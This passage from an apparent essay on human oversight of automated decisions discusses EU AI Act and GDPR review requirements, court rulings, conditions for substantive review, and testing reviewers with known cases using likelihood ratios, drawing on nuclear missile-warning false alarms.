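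The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover military systems, but it is more specific about what a reviewer must be able to do. Under Article 14, people overseeing high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. A separate article requires organizations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone it until December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

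Courts have more experience with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have serious effects on a person. In 2018 guidance, European data-protection authorities said that companies can't avoid the article by having an employee click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22.

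Two judgments show that courts consider more than whether a person was involved. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's dismissal of drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. It found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown its reviewers' knowledge or qualifications. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The test was how much the score influenced the outcome, which is close to asking whether the reviewer ever departs from it.

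### Conditions that a review has to meet

These texts and the cases of fast human review suggest six conditions for a substantive review. The reviewer needs independent evidence, competence, authority to refuse, a tolerable outcome if they do nothing, a manageable workload and enough time. The conditions are not equally important, and some can make up for a lack of others.

A human review is substantive only if the reviewer has the authority to refuse. That authority has to exist in practice as well as on paper, because an officer who expects to lose his job for a mistaken refusal may never refuse. A refusal must also take effect, because otherwise even a reviewer with perfect judgment could not change the outcome.

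The reviewer also needs information that the computer has not used, usually independent evidence such as a reading from a second sensor. Background knowledge can sometimes serve instead, as when Stanislav Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. An incoherent display, like the one in June 1980, can also reveal an error, but reviewers can't rely on errors showing up that way.

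A reviewer needs some competence and some time, and more of one can reduce the need for the other, but neither makes up for missing evidence. An experienced officer may read a sensor display in seconds. A less experienced one could do nearly as well with a simple rule, such as refusing to confirm an attack when the direct sensor data and the processed display disagree.

The minimum time for a review depends on the checks the reviewer has to make. On June 3, 1980, NORAD took three minutes to report that the sensors were clear. An officer with a two-minute deadline would have had to answer before that report arrived, though he could have looked at the data coming directly from the sensors. Radar confirmation of a missile from Russia would have taken even longer. Two minutes can therefore be enough to find a fault between the sensors and the screen, but not to check whether radar confirms a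 satellite warning.

Designers can estimate how long a review needs in any system by listing the checks that could change the answer and timing each one, including the time needed to read the result and send a refusal. Checks that can run at the same time take only as long as the slowest one. A check that takes longer than the decision window is not really part of the review, even if the written procedure includes it. The time needed varies between systems, but a government can use this method to find out whether its own deadline is too short.

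Workload determines how much time and attention each case gets. An organization can improve an overloaded review by adding reviewers or sending them fewer cases. It is harder to reduce the workload of a president, who has only one warning to consider but may also have to evacuate, listen to advisers and read a list of targets within the same few minutes.

A review can be substantive without a tolerable default, because such a default doesn't make anyone's judgment more accurate. But when waiting is safe, a reviewer who is still unsure can leave the question open and take more time. Proposals to ride out an attack work this way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest giving self-driving cars separate lanes if they can't deal safely with cyclists. A safe default can't replace attention, though. Testers of programming agents could take as long as they liked, and most still approved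 a dangerous command.

### Measuring a review with known cases

An organization can test whether its reviewers add anything by mixing cases with known answers into their work and counting how many they approve correctly and how many wrongly. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Software adds the image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns right away whether they missed it.

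Suppose reviewers see 100 true alarms and 100 false ones, in random order. They approve 95 of the true alarms and 90 of the false ones. Then h1 is 0.95 and h0 is 0.90, and the likelihood ratio is

0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

An approval from these reviewers provides almost no information about whether an alarm is real. If the odds that it was real were 1 to 99 before the review, they are about 1 to 94 after an approval. Someone who looked only at the true alarms would still think the reviewers were excellent, because they got 95 percent of those right.

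The tester should report the approval rates for true and false alarms as well as their ratio, because refusals can be informative when approvals are not. These reviewers refused 5 percent of true alarms and 10 percent of false ones, so a refusal cuts the odds of a real attack in half. A reviewer who approved every true alarm and 90 percent of the false ones would have a ratio of only 1.11, but every refusal would be correct.

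Chance also affects the result. With 100 alarms of each kind, the 95 percent margin of error puts the true ratio between about 0.97 and 1.14. The test can't rule out that the reviewers add nothing, but it shows that their ratio is well below 2.

Proving that a review is good takes many more cases. A tester would have to present about 300 false alarms and see none approved to show with 95 percent confidence that a reviewer approves no more than 1 percent of them. That 1 percent limit is roughly the standard needed at odds of 1 to 99.

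Testers can also find out how much time reviewers need by randomly giving them different deadlines for cases of similar difficulty. The figures below are invented.

| Time allowed | True alarms approved | False alarms approved | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| 6 minutes | 94% | 40% | 2.35 |
| 12 minutes | 94% | 38% | 2.47 |

Here the reviewers make good use of the time between two and six minutes but gain very little from the next six. New evidence probably arrives during those four minutes, such as a phoned answer from another command post. A longer deadline would help little unless it brought in another source of evidence. If both approval rates had fallen together, the extra time would only have made people more reluctant to approve. Testers could check whether the calls help by taking away the phone in some cases and seeing whether the results change.

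Asking reviewers to record their reasons helps to separate good judgment from luck. Two officers might both correctly dismiss a false alarm, one because two radars show nothing and the other because they assume alarms are always false. Only the first has used evidence that would also reveal a real attack. The record should be short and, if possible, made before the reviewer learns the answer, since people readily invent better reasons afterward. Testers can compare it with computer logs of what the reviewer opened. Writing takes time, so a test that requires reasons should allow for it or record what people say aloud.

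### Events that have never happened

These methods work well for baggage because guns turn up in bags and screeners see thousands of bags. In missile warning, testers can use foreign test launches to estimate h1 for recognizing a rocket in flight, but not for recognizing an attack. Designers have to invent the attacks, so the test repeats their assumptions, a weakness Thompson found in simulations generally.

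The false cases have the same weakness, because testers can insert only the kinds of fault they already know about. The measured h0 is therefore probably too low for new kinds of fault.

Secrecy is also a problem. Baggage screeners don't know in advance which guns are fake, so they treat every image as real. Officers could not safely slip fake attacks into the live warning network, since stray exercise data caused the alarm of November 1979. Even if they could, a crew that got one fake attack a week would have good reason to doubt a real one, so the tests would lower the h1 they were supposed to measure. Testers can avoid this by using a separate simulator, but then the crew knows that nothing is at stake.

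Failing a simulator test is more informative than passing one. Reviewers who approve 90 percent of familiar false alarms in a quiet simulator are unlikely to do better with an unfamiliar one in a real crisis, but even reviewers who catch them all may still fail there. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross calls for tests of autonomous weapons to include realistic and varied conditions, which it describes as essential to meaningful control. Tests of warning crews could include tiring shifts, broken phone lines and an invented political crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls for regular independent reviews of how AI affects nuclear safety, which could include such tests.

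A president would be the hardest reviewer to test. Judging 300 false alarms at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, and the test would have to be repeated for each new president. Researchers could test former officials instead, but people differ so much in how much they defer to a computer that the results might not apply to whoever holds the office.
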